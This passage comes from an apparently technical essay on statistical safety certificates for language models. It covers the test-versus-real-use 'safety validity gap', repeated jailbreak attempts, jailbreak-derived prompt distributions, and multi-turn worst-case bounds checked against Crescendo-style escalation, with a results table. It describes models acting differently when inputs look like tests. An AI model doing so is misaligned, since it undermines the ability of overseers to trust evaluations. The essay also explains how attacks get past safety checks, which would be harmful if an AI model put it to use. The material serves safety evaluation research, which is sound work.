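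A more direct approach is to compare behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) defines the *safety validity gap* as the difference in a safety score between two contexts that have the same meaning but differ in how much they look like a test. A tester could certify this gap much as they would certify bias, by drawing random pairs of prompts that differ only in that respect. The gap can go in either direction, since a model may also comply more readily with a harmful request if it takes the request to be hypothetical.

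Real prompts are again the best solution. If the tester draws conversations at random from actual use and sends them with the same system prompt and tools, nothing in the input distinguishes the test from real use, and the model receives only its input. This works less well for long conversations than for single questions, because the recorded user was responding to another model's answers. Template prompts are much easier to recognize, since few patients would write "Chandler Bing → (actor) → (birth date) → ?" or start a question with 100 random tokens.

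### Attackers who keep trying

A certificate gives the probability that one random prompt causes a failure, but an attacker can send many. If each try is independent and has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 18%, and at 0.1% it is 2%. To keep the chance below 5%, a company would need a failure rate of at most 0.26%. Establishing that rate takes 1,169 tests without a failure.

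This calculation assumes the attacker draws a new prompt each time. Repeating one prompt works equally well if the model fails 5% of the time on every prompt, but not if it always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the others. In the second case, once an attacker finds a prompt that works, anyone can reuse it. Real attackers also learn from refusals, so their later tries may have a better chance than the first.

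Defenders of certificates reply that a prompt distribution can include attacks. Chaudhary and colleagues build their distributions from jailbreaks, and Suresh and colleagues combine each request with 100 to 200 hostile system prompts. Such certificates are informative when the failure rate is high, because an attacker could generate prompts the same way. For a sentence where GPT-4 gave a biased answer to 10% of the jailbreak mixtures, an attacker who tried 20 random mixtures would get at least one biased answer 88% of the time.

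A low failure rate provides limited reassurance, because a more effective attack may have almost no probability under the distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their specifications describe average behavior, since their prefixes are not provably the worst ones.

### Worst-case certificates for conversations

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, published in August 2026, aims to give a lower bound on the probability that a model stays safe for a given number of turns against a worst-case opponent. The opponent can adapt to the conversation but can change each reference message by at most five characters.

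To improve on multiplying the bounds for each turn, the paper sorts 500 harmless conversations into four clusters by meaning. It estimates how likely the model is to stay safe within a cluster and when moving to another, then finds the most dangerous sequence of clusters. It also assumes that a safe conversation usually keeps most of its safety margin from one turn to the next.

The table compares the resulting bounds with the share of conversations that stayed safe under a gradually escalating attack in the style of Crescendo.

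| Model | Turns | Simple product | Improved bound | Observed safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 58% |
| Llama-2 7B | 5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Llama-2 7B | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 22% |

The improved bounds are still low, and after 20 turns the guarantee for Llama-2 is almost useless. Each observed rate comes from 100 trials. The paper reports 95% Clopper–Pearson margins of at most 5 points, but the margin for 55 safe conversations out of 100 is about 10 points. All the observed rates are still above the bounds.

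The assumptions are a bigger problem. The clusters come from harmless conversations, so they may not include the situations an attacker would steer the model into. The theorems require the distance assumption to hold for every safe conversation, but the experiments only estimate it from samples, which can miss the worst conversations. The default judge is a list of refusal phrases and unsafe keywords.

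Above all, real attackers don't limit themselves to changing five characters. The gradual attack in the table falls outside the formal guarantee, so only the experiment shows that the bounds held against it. The paper cites reports that the original Crescendo attack almost always succeeds against commercial models in fewer than ten turns. If an attack succeeded that often against GPT-4o, the model's safety would be far below the certified 0.32, without contradicting the theorem. For a company worried about persuasive attackers, sampled conversations with freely written questions are a more relevant test, although they bound only the average over the questions that the testers' models wrote.
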